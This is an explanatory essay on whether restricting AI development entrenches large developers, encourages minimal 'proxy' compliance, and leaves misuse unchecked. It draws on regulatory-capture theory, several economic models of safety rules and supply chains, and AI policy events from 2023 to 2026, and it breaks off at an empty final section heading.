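# Whether restricting AI development entrenches large firms and leaves misuse unaddressed

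## What the objection claims and how it could be tested

Restrictions on artificial intelligence are rules that forbid, delay or set conditions on building, releasing or using AI systems. Most of the debate concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which a company trains once at great expense and then sells for thousands of uses. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. Lawmakers call these companies frontier developers, though each law sets its own threshold.

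Some AI companies have asked governments to regulate them, and critics suspect their motives. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted a new AI regulator, but at a US Senate hearing in May 2023 he warned of rules that amount to "greenwashing", under which "nothing really happens" except that the burden keeps small competitors out (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). Later critics add that criminals will keep using AI whatever the rules are. The objection therefore combines separate claims about competitors, safety staff and criminals.

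### Three claims

The entrenchment claim is that restrictions give large, leading firms a lasting advantage by making it harder for rivals to enter or grow. Regulatory capture is a related but broader charge that regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. A law can entrench the leading firms without having been captured, and an industry can also capture a law by keeping it weak.

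The proxy-compliance claim is that companies under pressure may meet the visible requirement while reducing harm by less than would be best for society, because regulators, courts and customers mostly reward the safety measures they can see. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), recalled an example from car regulation. American cars got catalytic converters to cut emissions, but the converters worked only with unleaded petrol, which cost more than leaded. Drivers who wanted to save money used leaded petrol, which ruined the converters. Every car had been fitted with a converter, but emissions ended up higher than they would have been with a slight change to the engines instead.

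The persistence claim is that serious misuse continues even when AI development is restricted. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause, as when a fraudster clones a voice. It differs from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, made the same distinction in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), separating the fear of losing control over the algorithms from the fear of losing control over what people do with them. Much of the persistence claim rests on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests and ban accounts, but it can't do either when people run downloaded weights on their own computers.

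Any of these claims can hold while the others fail. Drug approval probably entrenches large firms while also making drugs safer. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), grants that such rules may improve health on balance, and adds that large established firms can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small innovators can. Proxy compliance can also occur without entrenchment. If a law requires only very large companies to publish a safety plan, a start-up pays nothing, and the plan may still change little inside the company that wrote it. Misuse can persist even without the other two problems. Developers of every size might build excellent safeguards at a cost they can afford while a fraud ring keeps using an open-weight model published abroad.

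The two claims are in some tension. If capable models are so cheap and plentiful that no rule can keep them from criminals, it is hard to see how the same rule could keep honest competitors out of the market. The usual answer is that a rule binds only those who operate openly, so a start-up with investors and customers has to get a licence while a criminal ignores the requirement. Wheeler compares this to pirate radio. The FCC once shut down a station in a Brooklyn attic that consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter, while law-abiding would-be broadcasters had to do without a frequency. That answer works for models that a small group can train or download. It works much less well for frontier models, because training them takes large facilities that are hard to hide.

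### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions differ in their effects, though critics often write as though they did not. A prohibition bars everyone from an activity, such as training models above some level. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a hostile account of that month's politics. A ban of this sort stops the leading firms from pulling further ahead and lets followers catch up to the limit, but it also protects from competition whatever the leaders have already built above it.

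Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves the firm or the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the white paper that many critics targeted, distinguished two points at which a government could require a licence. A deployment licence resembles drug approval: the developer may train the model but needs permission to release it widely. A development licence is required earlier, and the paper's reasons for it are that thieves can steal a model before release and that companies already use unreleased models internally. Requiring a licence earlier gives the licensing body more power over who may compete.

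Under disclosure and audit duties, a company may proceed if it publishes its safety plans, reports incidents or lets outsiders examine its work. Under liability, it needs no permission or paperwork in advance but pays if its product does harm. Senator Josh Hawley preferred liability at the 2023 hearing, arguing that regulators usually end up controlled by the firms they oversee, and proposed letting injured people sue.

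Limits on releasing a model can come from a law, the company itself or informal pressure. In spring 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. No statute gave the government that power. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

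Lawmakers can attach a coverage threshold to any of these rules, so that it applies only above a certain level of revenue, spending or computing power. For instance, a 2026 Utah bill imposed disclosure duties only on frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*.

### The arithmetic of fixed costs

Suppose a rule requires an outside audit, a compliance officer and legal advice, which together cost $2 million a year whatever the firm's size. Economists call this a fixed cost. It equals 20% of revenue for a firm with $10 million in revenue, but 0.004% for a firm with $50 billion. If the small firm keeps half of each dollar of sales after paying to serve its customers, it needs another $4 million in sales, a 40% increase, to make up for the expense.

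Liability behaves differently because it grows with the harm a product does. If both firms' products cause one cent of compensable harm per dollar of sales, the small firm pays $100,000 and the large one $500 million, which is 1% of revenue for each. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) bases the current form of the objection on this contrast, arguing that a large company can easily absorb audits and a start-up cannot, whereas liability would cost Anthropic real money. The contrast is sound but incomplete, because defending a lawsuit also has a fixed cost and a court cannot collect more than a firm owns. A $10 million company whose model contributed to a $1 billion disaster would go bankrupt and leave nearly all the damage unpaid, so this limit on liability is easier on small firms but makes for weak safety policy.

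How much the $2 million matters also depends on which small firm has to pay it. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, put the price of training a leading model at about $100 million. For a challenger who can raise that sum, a $2 million duty would add only 2%. But the open-weight model Falcon, one of the best of its kind in mid-2023, needed only 384 graphics processors for 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimated that this cost under $1 million. The same duty would have cost Falcon's makers more than twice as much as the training. A flat compliance cost therefore mainly harms developers behind the frontier, who were never going to overtake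 OpenAI, and a coverage threshold can exempt exactly those developers.

### Why a firm might want to be regulated

The theory behind the entrenchment claim goes back at least to 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry can want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Stigler also explained why firms often prefer entry control to cash. American oil import quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, though a $2.5 billion subsidy would have pleased the industry just as much. But refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted, whereas limits on entry keep the gain among existing firms.

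People who cite Stigler against AI rules tend to overlook that regulation can favor small firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have political influence out of proportion to their output. On this theory, regulation is certain to hurt only firms that do not exist yet, and it may benefit small existing ones. People also overlook that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. A generally admiring essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses, citing mainly the line about acquired regulation.

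Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, supplied the political half of the theory. In his example, Baptists campaign for laws that close bars on Sunday because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support the same laws because they sell liquor when the bars are shut. The legislator gets a moral reason from one group and resources from the other. In the AI version, researchers who fear catastrophe are the Baptists and companies that expect to gain from the rules are the bootleggers. The theory explains how a law comes to pass, and the Baptists may well be right about the harm, so finding a bootlegger does not refute the case for the law, though critics commonly treat it as a refutation. Yandle also noticed that regulators like simple, uniform rules because these are cheap to enforce and leave less room for mistaken decisions. This is one reason to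 take the proxy-compliance claim seriously even where no company has lobbied.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman worked out when a firm gains from a rule that costs it money too. In the model of Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, one dominant firm faces a fringe of small competitors. A product standard raises everyone's costs. The small firms cut their output, the market price rises, and the dominant firm sells at the higher price. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Holding its output fixed, the condition works out as

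$$\frac{\Delta MC_F}{1+\dfrac{\varepsilon}{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_S}} \;>\; \Delta AC_D$$

where ΔMC_F is the rise in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), ΔAC_D the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, σ the dominant firm's market share, and ε and ε_S measure how strongly buyers and fringe firms respond to price. Take a dominant firm with 60% of the market, ε = 1 and ε_S = 2. The denominator is then 2.25, so a standard that adds $9 to the fringe's cost per unit raises the price by $4. The dominant firm comes out ahead as long as its own cost goes up by less than $4 per unit.

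If buyers have a perfect substitute at a fixed price, ε is infinite, the left side falls to zero and the dominant firm gains nothing. An AI company whose customers can switch to a free open-weight model is close to this position, so it has a motive to want the rule to cover open-weight models too. The other complication is that audits and licence applications are mostly fixed costs, which don't change marginal cost and so don't make an existing rival raise its price. Instead, they reduce competition by leading firms to leave the market or never enter it. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) therefore treats a potential entrant's average cost as the relevant one.

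The 1984 paper is also the most useful of these works for testing the objection. A rule can raise both consumers' welfare and a favoured group's profits, so evidence that some firms profit does not show that the rule is bad. But if a regulation could not plausibly raise rivals' costs enough to increase the leading firms' profits, the analysis can rule out profit-seeking by those firms as the explanation for it. Salop and colleagues admitted that there was very little decisive evidence of such profit-seeking, at least as the only explanation for rules of this kind.

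### From the licensing proposals to 2026

The AI dispute took its present form at the May 2023 hearing, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that rules should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation also testified for licensing, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a legislative framework, as *Certified Safe* (2024) records. The large companies were divided. Axios reported in July 2023 that Microsoft wanted licences for "highly capable" models, with computing power as a provisional test, while Google and IBM preferred to leave AI to existing agencies, and IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle".

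Narayanan and Kapoor answered that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, that falling training costs meant it could help for a few years at most, and that it would concentrate the market in the meantime. Howard objected that nobody can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm, so the only safe policy under such a law would be to give only a few companies access to the full models, which would give those companies dangerous power. Wheeler, drawing on experience with more than three million FCC licences, argued that a licence excludes others and ends up protecting its holder. He proposed standards for the effects of all AI products and a new agency to enforce them.

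Defenders of regulation conceded part of the objection from the start. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended licences only for the highest-risk activities, said they might be excessive for 2023 models, and suggested subsidies to reduce small firms' compliance costs. It also said that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, and that those designing it should actively work against this.

The positions have since shifted. Fortune (2025) described Altman's testimony in May 2025 as "worlds away" from the call for licensing. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He has also said repeatedly that rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, as Lawfare points out. When Amodei called in September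 2026 for the leading companies to slow down together, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, responded with the accusation of a "cartel". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* made the same charge and added that the rules would strangle new companies "in the cradle".

### What evidence can settle, and the problem of computing costs

Each claim needs its own evidence. For entrenchment, economic models can show which effects are possible and under what conditions, but not how large they are. Economists can estimate the size of these effects in other regulated industries by counting firms before and after a rule takes effect, though findings about banks or drug makers may not apply to AI. The text of a law shows whom it binds and roughly what it requires, but not how strictly it is enforced. Lobbying records show what companies expect to gain or lose, though companies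 can be mistaken. Money spent against a bill is better evidence of those expectations than testimony supporting regulation in general.

The best evidence on proxy compliance comes from audits and case histories that compare what a company promised with what it did. A safety report with little detail is weak evidence on its own, because a company may do more than it publishes.

The claim that misuse persists despite restrictions is the easiest to support and the easiest to misread. Reports of misuse are proof that it happens, but they can't be used to calculate how often, because they leave out most of what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. They also can't be used to count the attempts that a safeguard blocked. Misuse can continue even when a measure reduces it, so testing a measure requires estimating how much harm would have occurred without it. Controlled experiments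 come closer to this than reports do, by comparing people who have a given model with people who have only older tools, or by attacking a safeguard to find out how long it holds.

The entrenchment claim is harder to test because the AI industry is already concentrated, and this can be explained without regulation. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) shows that training a leading model has a very high fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs very little. If training costs $100 million, a company with one million customers must recover $100 from each, while a company with 50 million customers needs only $2 from each. The larger company can undercut the smaller one, so the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. Scarce chips, data and skilled staff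 also favour concentration. The paper found lively competition among less capable models. It describes the market in mid-2023, when AI licensing in the United States was still only a proposal.

The sums have grown since. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), a partisan column, reports capital spending on AI data centres and related equipment of about $450 billion in 2025 and a projected $700–870 billion in 2026. Not all of that pays for training. Even so, an audit costing a few million dollars cannot be what keeps a newcomer from developing frontier models. A licensing body could keep one out by refusing permission, because no amount of money gets round a refusal. The entrenchment claim is therefore much stronger against licensing than against disclosure duties.

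Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper over time, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, but the cost of staying at the frontier has risen. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. Falling costs support the persistence claim, because more people can afford to match what was recently a frontier model. Whether a firm can challenge the leaders, however, depends on the rising cost of staying at the frontier.

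Causation may also run from concentration to regulation. Vipra and Korinek warn that concentration can lead to regulatory capture, so a market with a few rich firms and friendly rules may have those rules because it was already concentrated. A count of leading firms is therefore very weak evidence about whether regulation entrenched them. Better evidence would be a change in the rate at which new developers appear after a rule takes effect, compared with a place without the rule, or a difference between firms just above and just below a coverage threshold.

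## Economic models of safety rules, market entry and minimal compliance

Salop and Scheffman worked out when a dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises everyone's costs, but their condition has no term for safety. In several recent models of the AI industry, companies choose how safe to make their products, and a regulator tries to change that choice. These models help identify which results follow from which assumptions, but none of them estimates the effect of an actual law.

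### A vendor that stops at the visible requirement

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) offers an explanation for proxy compliance, in which a company does the visible part of safety work and skimps on the rest. In its model, a vendor sells an AI system to a deployer, a company such as a bank that builds the system into its own work. The vendor chooses how open to inspection the system will be (t), which covers documentation, standard test results and access for auditors. It also chooses how much mitigation to do (e), meaning work that actually lowers the chance of harm. The deployer buys only if t reaches a floor, for instance because its procurement rules require a certificate. It then chooses how closely to monitor the system (m). If harm follows and there is usable evidence, a regulator fines the vendor.

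Once the vendor has made the sale, its payoff is

$$U_V = B - \tfrac{1}{2}k_t t^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}k_e e^2 - \lambda F\,(\theta - e)\,[\,p(t,m)+\Delta\,]$$

Here B is the income from the sale, and the next two terms are the costs of openness and of mitigation. The chance of harm is θ without any mitigation and θ − e with it. λF is the scale of the fine. The term p is the chance that the vendor's openness and the deployer's monitoring together produce usable evidence, and Δ is the extra exposure that independent auditors create. The deployer's payoff is

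$$U_D = V - I - \tfrac{1}{2}k_m m^2 - \kappa\,(\theta-e)\left[1-\frac{\delta}{1+s}\,p(t,m)\right]$$

where V is the value of the system, I the cost of integrating it and κ the deployer's exposure to the harm. A deployer with evidence can recover a share δ of its loss by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. The switching cost s shrinks that share, because nobody believes the threat of a company that has built its whole workflow around one vendor's model.

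Solving such a model starts with the last move, the deployer's choice of how much to monitor. A deployer with high switching costs gains little from evidence, so it monitors little. The vendor foresees this and is only as open as the rules require, because further openness would win no more sales and would give the regulator more evidence. It then mitigates until further mitigation would cost more than the fines it would avoid. Mitigation also benefits the vendor slightly by giving the deployer less reason to monitor. When fines are small or evidence is scarce, the result is proxy compliance.

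In the paper's worked example, the initial chance of harm is 0.6, the floor is 0.2, and every other parameter except s and Δ equals 1. Eliminating the harm would cost the vendor 0.18 and save society 0.6, so the best level of mitigation is 0.6. With a switching cost (s) of 9 and no independent audit, the vendor chooses 0.23 and expected harm is 0.37. If the switching cost falls to 1, mitigation rises to 0.33 and expected harm falls to 0.27. Adding audits with Δ = 1 raises mitigation to 0.60 and reduces expected harm to zero.

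In that last step, the audits eliminate the harm, and easier switching isn't needed. Burnat and Davidson's appendix shows that an audit strength of 0.42 is enough at any switching cost. With no audit, the same equations give mitigation of only about 0.39 even when the switching cost is zero, so easier switching can't eliminate the harm alone.

The equations also count against dismissing visible safety measures as theatre. Removing the floor while leaving the switching cost at 9 lowers mitigation from 0.23 to about 0.09. Doubling the floor to 0.4 raises mitigation to about 0.35, slightly more than easier switching achieves. Paperwork increases mitigation here because it leaves evidence that makes fines more likely. Proxy compliance therefore falls short in this model, but the visible requirement still reduces harm. Yandle's catalytic converters were a worse case because the visible device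 replaced a better remedy. That can't happen in Burnat and Davidson's model, where openness and mitigation don't compete for the same budget.

The value of the audit result depends on what Δ means in practice. Only tests that the vendor can't shape count towards Δ, while documents that the vendor writes and controls count towards t. Burnat and Davidson warn that an auditor and the company it examines may share an interest in looking rigorous, and such an audit would add almost nothing.

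### Liability and firms that cannot pay

A fine in this model requires evidence, and the vendor partly controls the evidence. Liability that depends directly on the harm avoids the problem. If the vendor expects to pay λ_O F_O for each unit of harm, whether or not a regulator has seen its records, its choice of mitigation becomes

$$e = \frac{\lambda F\,[H+\Delta]+\lambda_O F_O}{k_e}$$

up to the point where no harm remains. H is the vendor's exposure to ordinary evidence, including the small bonus for discouraging monitoring. A vendor can keep H low by staying at the openness floor, but the only way for it to reduce the liability bill is to reduce the harm. In the worked example, liability of 0.42 per unit of harm is enough to eliminate it, the same figure as for audits.

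The figures match because the two terms enter the equation in the same way, so the algebra gives no reason to prefer liability to audits. The choice has to depend on which is easier to put into practice. Burnat and Davidson cite Shavell (1984) for the principle that the choice between liability and safety regulation depends on who has what information. A regulator that knows which precautions are worthwhile can require them. If only the company knows, liability lets it find the cheapest precautions, and a court has to examine only what went wrong.

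Someone still has to trace the harm to the system and prove it, which is rarely easy in court, so the detection problem partly returns. Burnat and Davidson call their version a benchmark and note that European law falls short of it. In October 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would only have made it easier for claimants to prove fault. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require fault, but a claimant must still show a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

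Bankruptcy also weakens liability. In the worked example, suppose the vendor's assets would cover only a fifth of the harm, so that liability is 0.2 instead of 1. With a switching cost of 9 and no audits, mitigation then reaches about 0.41, leaving expected harm of 0.19. These figures are optimistic because they assume the vendor can also pay the regulator's fines. A large company has the same weak incentive if victims can successfully sue it in only one case out of five.

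Under laws that exempt small developers, a developer below the coverage threshold faces no audit and little effective liability for a large disaster. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to take care, but the premium would also be a barrier to entry. Defenders of regulation who answer the entrenchment claim with exemptions, and critics who would replace regulation with lawsuits, both leave small developers with little incentive to prevent such a disaster.

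### When a rule lets the model maker do less

Most AI products involve at least two companies. A large developer trains a general-purpose model, and an application builder adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines the effects of a safety rule that binds only one of the two.

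In the simplest version of their model, the model maker moves first and brings the product's safety from zero to β₀. The builder then raises it to β₁. Each company's cost grows with the square of what it adds. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety, and the model maker receives a share δ of that revenue:

$$U_G=\delta r\beta_1-c_0\beta_0^2 \qquad\qquad U_D=(1-\delta)\,r\beta_1-c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

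U_G is the model maker's profit and U_D the builder's. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

Suppose both cost coefficients are 1 and each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally. Without regulation, the builder adds safety until the last bit costs as much as the builder earns from it. This happens at 0.5 units, however much safety the model maker has already added. The model maker also adds 0.5, so final safety is 1.0 and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

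Now a regulator bars the builder from selling anything with safety below 0.9, a level the product already exceeds. The model maker can then invest nothing in safety, because the builder will supply the whole 0.9 itself to stay in the market. This costs the builder 0.81 out of revenue of 0.90, so it still makes 0.09 by complying. The model maker's profit rises to 0.90, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

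With these numbers the rule backfires for floors between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, the model maker would lose more revenue by withdrawing than it would save. Above 1.0, the floor does raise safety, though the model maker then contributes just enough to keep the builder in business and takes all the profit. Above 4, neither company will make the product. The same formulas show what happens when the rule binds the model maker, or both companies:

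| Legal floor | Model maker's investment | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Builder 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Builder 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Model maker 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Model maker 1.0, builder 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The table is also relevant to entrenchment. A rule that covers only builders moves profit to the large upstream company that makes the model, and a rule that covers only that company moves profit to the builder. Regulating the uses of AI instead of the models is a common alternative to licensing, and on these numbers the largest developers should like it best. The profit columns are based on a fixed revenue split, but in the full model the companies bargain over the split after the regulator announces the rule, and a builder that expects a heavier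 burden would ask for a larger share.

Laufer and colleagues proved that for every fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, equal or not, some floor below the unregulated safety level backfires. They also constructed a case in which a floor backfires after the companies bargain over the split, and simulations with other standard bargaining rules gave the same outcome. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the model maker gets more of the revenue. They then added performance as a second quality that both companies can invest in. In a numerical example with one model maker and three builders, a floor of 1.2 for the builders lowered safety in two of the three applications.

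In the more hopeful case in the last row of the table, floors on both companies double safety and raise each company's profit by a third. Without a rule, each company bears the full cost of any extra safety but gets only half the revenue from it, so both invest too little even by their own standards. They might promise each other to do more, but the builder moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. The floors make the promises binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

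If this explanation is right, a company's request for rules is poor evidence of attempted capture, because a company with no wish to harm its rivals could want the same rules. But in the economic model, the company gains from rules that bind its business partner, and there are no rival developers. The economic model can explain why an AI developer would want duties for the companies that build on its AI model, but not why it would want duties for open-weight competitors.

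In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer defines a weak rule as a floor at or below the safety level that the companies would have reached anyway. A modest rule in an industry that does very little about safety is therefore not weak, and it wouldn't backfire. The later abstract of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* refers to rules that fall "predominantly" on builders, so a law that also places a token duty on model makers may still backfire.

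### Competing builders and a fee agreed later

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied a similar supply chain and found no backfiring. A single provider serves several companies that compete with one another. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot, which may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then bargains over a fee with each agency, the agencies do further safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

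$$c_i = a + \frac{b}{(k_i+n^{\rho})^{\eta}}$$

where n is the amount of safety data that the provider collects and k_i the amount that agency i collects. Because ρ is less than 1, the provider's general-purpose data help less and less as they accumulate. The second term is the cost of accidents, which falls as the safety data grow.

Each agency's target for its total safety data is the point at which another example costs as much as it saves. The agency subtracts what the provider has already supplied and collects the rest itself. Competition raises the target because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. The business it takes is a gain for the agency but not for the industry. By Tsoy's formulas, with ten agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), an agency's private return from cutting accident costs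 is four times the industry's return. But more competitors also mean fewer sales for each agency, which can lower the target.

The provider tends to invest too little because it pays for the training before it negotiates the fee, and it receives only part of the benefit to the agencies. Suppose ten agencies each have a target of 8, and data cost the same for everyone. Suppose also that ρ is 0.5 and the provider wins half of the gains in bargaining over a flat subscription. Given that target, the industry would profit most if the provider collected 25 units of data, worth 5 to each agency, and each agency added 3. Instead, the provider collects 6.25 units, worth 2.5 to each agency, and each agency adds 5.5.

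Safety is 8 in both cases, but the industry spends about 12% more in total when ten agencies separately do work that the provider could have done once. The provider's underinvestment makes products less safe only when the agencies don't make up for it.

In this model, a minimum safety level for the agencies has no effect if it is below their existing target, and a higher one raises safety without lowering the provider's investment. A minimum for the provider never lowers total safety either. But strict rules reduce profits, and if they are strict enough, the agencies stop using the provider's model or the provider leaves the market. Tsoy gives no estimate of how strict that would be. Because there is only one provider, its exit ends the product. In a market with several, the weakest would presumably leave first and its customers would go to the remaining providers. This is the classic entrenchment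 claim, but Tsoy's model doesn't cover that case.

Tsoy discusses open-weight models in an appendix. An agency that can fall back on a free model can negotiate lower fees from the provider, while safety investment stays the same. An agency that switches to the free model generally ends up with less safety in total, because it loses the provider's contribution. Because lower fees leave the provider with less money to comply with a strict rule, the rule is more likely to drive it out of the market where good open-weight models are available.

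The appendix shows that if a lawmaker moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider passes the expected cost on through its fee, and everyone invests and earns what they did before. Adding new liability usually leads to more safety, but if most accidents are unavoidable, it can shrink the business so much that safety investment falls. Legislators spend a lot of effort on how to divide responsibility between model makers and those who build on them. For payments after an accident, Tsoy's result implies that the total matters much more than the division, as long as the companies can bargain freely and can afford to pay.

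### Scrutiny that helps a newcomer

None of these models includes a new company trying to compete with an established developer. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) focuses on this case and finds that pressure on a leading company to be safe can make entry easier, which goes against the entrenchment claim.

One economic analysis represents model training as a regression problem with two goals, usefulness and safety, because mathematicians understand regression well and its errors shrink with more data, much as a language model's do. Each company labels some of its training examples with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest answer, and the two sometimes differ. The more examples it labels for safety, the less useful its model becomes. Each company must keep its safety violations below a limit to avoid damaging its reputation. The limit is stricter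 for the incumbent because regulators, journalists and a larger user base watch it more closely. The entry threshold is the number of examples a newcomer needs to match the incumbent's performance.

One might expect an incumbent with unlimited data to be unbeatable. It isn't, because no amount of data removes the conflict between the two goals. If the newcomer has no safety limit at all, its entry threshold is finite and follows

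$$N_E \propto G^{-1/\nu}$$

where G is the performance that the incumbent loses by respecting its limit, and ν describes how quickly errors shrink as data grow. Jagadeesan and colleagues use 0.34 for ν, an estimate from actual language models. At that value, doubling the incumbent's loss cuts the newcomer's data requirement to about an eighth. The loss itself grows with the square of the share of data labelled for safety. An incumbent that goes from 10% to 20% therefore makes entry roughly 59 times easier, measured in data.

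A newcomer has less of an advantage over an incumbent with limited data. If the incumbent's dataset is small, the newcomer needs about as much data as the incumbent has. In a middle range, a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data multiplies the newcomer's requirement by only 5.6. Beyond that range, more data gives the incumbent almost no additional protection.

The newcomer can catch an incumbent with unlimited data only if the newcomer's safety limit is looser. When both companies face limits, halving the gap between their losses multiplies the newcomer's data requirement by about 8, and by about 15 once the gap is small. A law that exempts small developers therefore spares them the fixed costs of compliance and also lets them offer a product that is more useful because it is less safe. A licensing regime with the same safety standard for everyone would remove the second advantage.

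Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge the downside, which they describe as a "race to the bottom for safety". In the limiting case with unlimited data, a newcomer without any constraint has a safety violation 56% greater than that of an incumbent that labels a fifth of its data for safety. If customers then move to the newcomer, the strict rule has made the market more competitive by moving people to the less safe product. This model suggests that using exemptions to increase competition means giving up some safety, although defenders often present exemptions as a way to have safety without entrenchment.

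The model also covers only entry. A newcomer that succeeds becomes large, attracts the same scrutiny as established firms and crosses the same legal thresholds, and so loses its advantage. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether the newcomer would then survive. They also assume that every user picks the AI model with the best overall performance, and measure the barrier to entry by how much data a newcomer needs. Vipra and Korinek put more weight on the fixed cost of training, and needing less data does little to help a newcomer without chips or capital.

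### Why the models disagree

Tsoy attributes the backfiring result to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The formulas also point to a difference in how builders behave without a rule, so competition alone is too simple an explanation. In Laufer's model, an unregulated builder adds 0.5 whatever the model maker has done, so a model maker that cuts its own effort ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A floor changes this by requiring the builder to make up for whatever the model maker leaves out. In Tsoy's model, the agencies already do that without a rule, so a weak floor gives the provider no new opportunity to cut its effort.

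The timing of the deal also matters. In Laufer's model, the companies agree on a revenue share before the model maker invests. In Tsoy's, the provider negotiates its fee after investing, so poor safety work lowers the fee. Which model is more realistic probably varies by contract. A large bank may well negotiate with OpenAI, but a small developer that buys access at a published price does not.

Both models assume that a builder can add the safety that a model maker leaves out. This is plausible for errors in summaries of clinical notes, since the builder can test the summaries and add human review. It is much less plausible for dangerous knowledge that the model retains from its original training. Laufer concedes in Fast Company Middle East that builders can't easily identify vulnerabilities inherited from the underlying model. If a builder can't fill the gap, a binding minimum safety standard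 for builders would force it out of the market, and the model maker would lose a customer.

Tsoy and Jagadeesan's group also make nearly opposite assumptions about safety and usefulness. Tsoy assumes that a company has already chosen its preferred balance between the two, so more safety data can only help by bringing it closer to that balance. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that the two goals conflict, which gives the newcomer its chance to enter. As the conflict shrinks, the entry threshold grows without limit. The entry result is therefore strongest for measures that users notice and dislike, such as frequent refusals. It hardly applies to securing a model against theft, which costs money but doesn't make the answers worse.

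A company may also respond to a rule by changing its prices. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a requirement that a developer publish all the information that helps others adapt its model. Such openness also makes a rival's model easier to adopt. An incumbent that expects to keep its customers may charge little at first, so that they gain experience with its model and stay. If the openness rule makes it impossible to keep them, the incumbent has no reason to charge little, so it raises its fee at once. Under some conditions, the harm from the higher fee outweighs the benefit of openness. The problem can disappear if customers' experience carries over to a rival's model. Easier switching helps here, as it does in Burnat and Davidson's model, where locked-in deployers stop monitoring. Together, the two results suggest that portability deserves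 more attention than it usually gets from people worried about entrenchment or safety.

Burnat and Davidson differ from the others in how they treat enforcement. Laufer and Tsoy assume that a company subject to a floor meets it. But the builder in the worked case spends 0.81 to keep a profit of 0.09, so it has a strong reason to look for a cheaper way to appear compliant. Nobody has yet modelled what the model maker would do if it expected the builder to cheat, and safety could fall well below 0.9.

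### What the models leave untested

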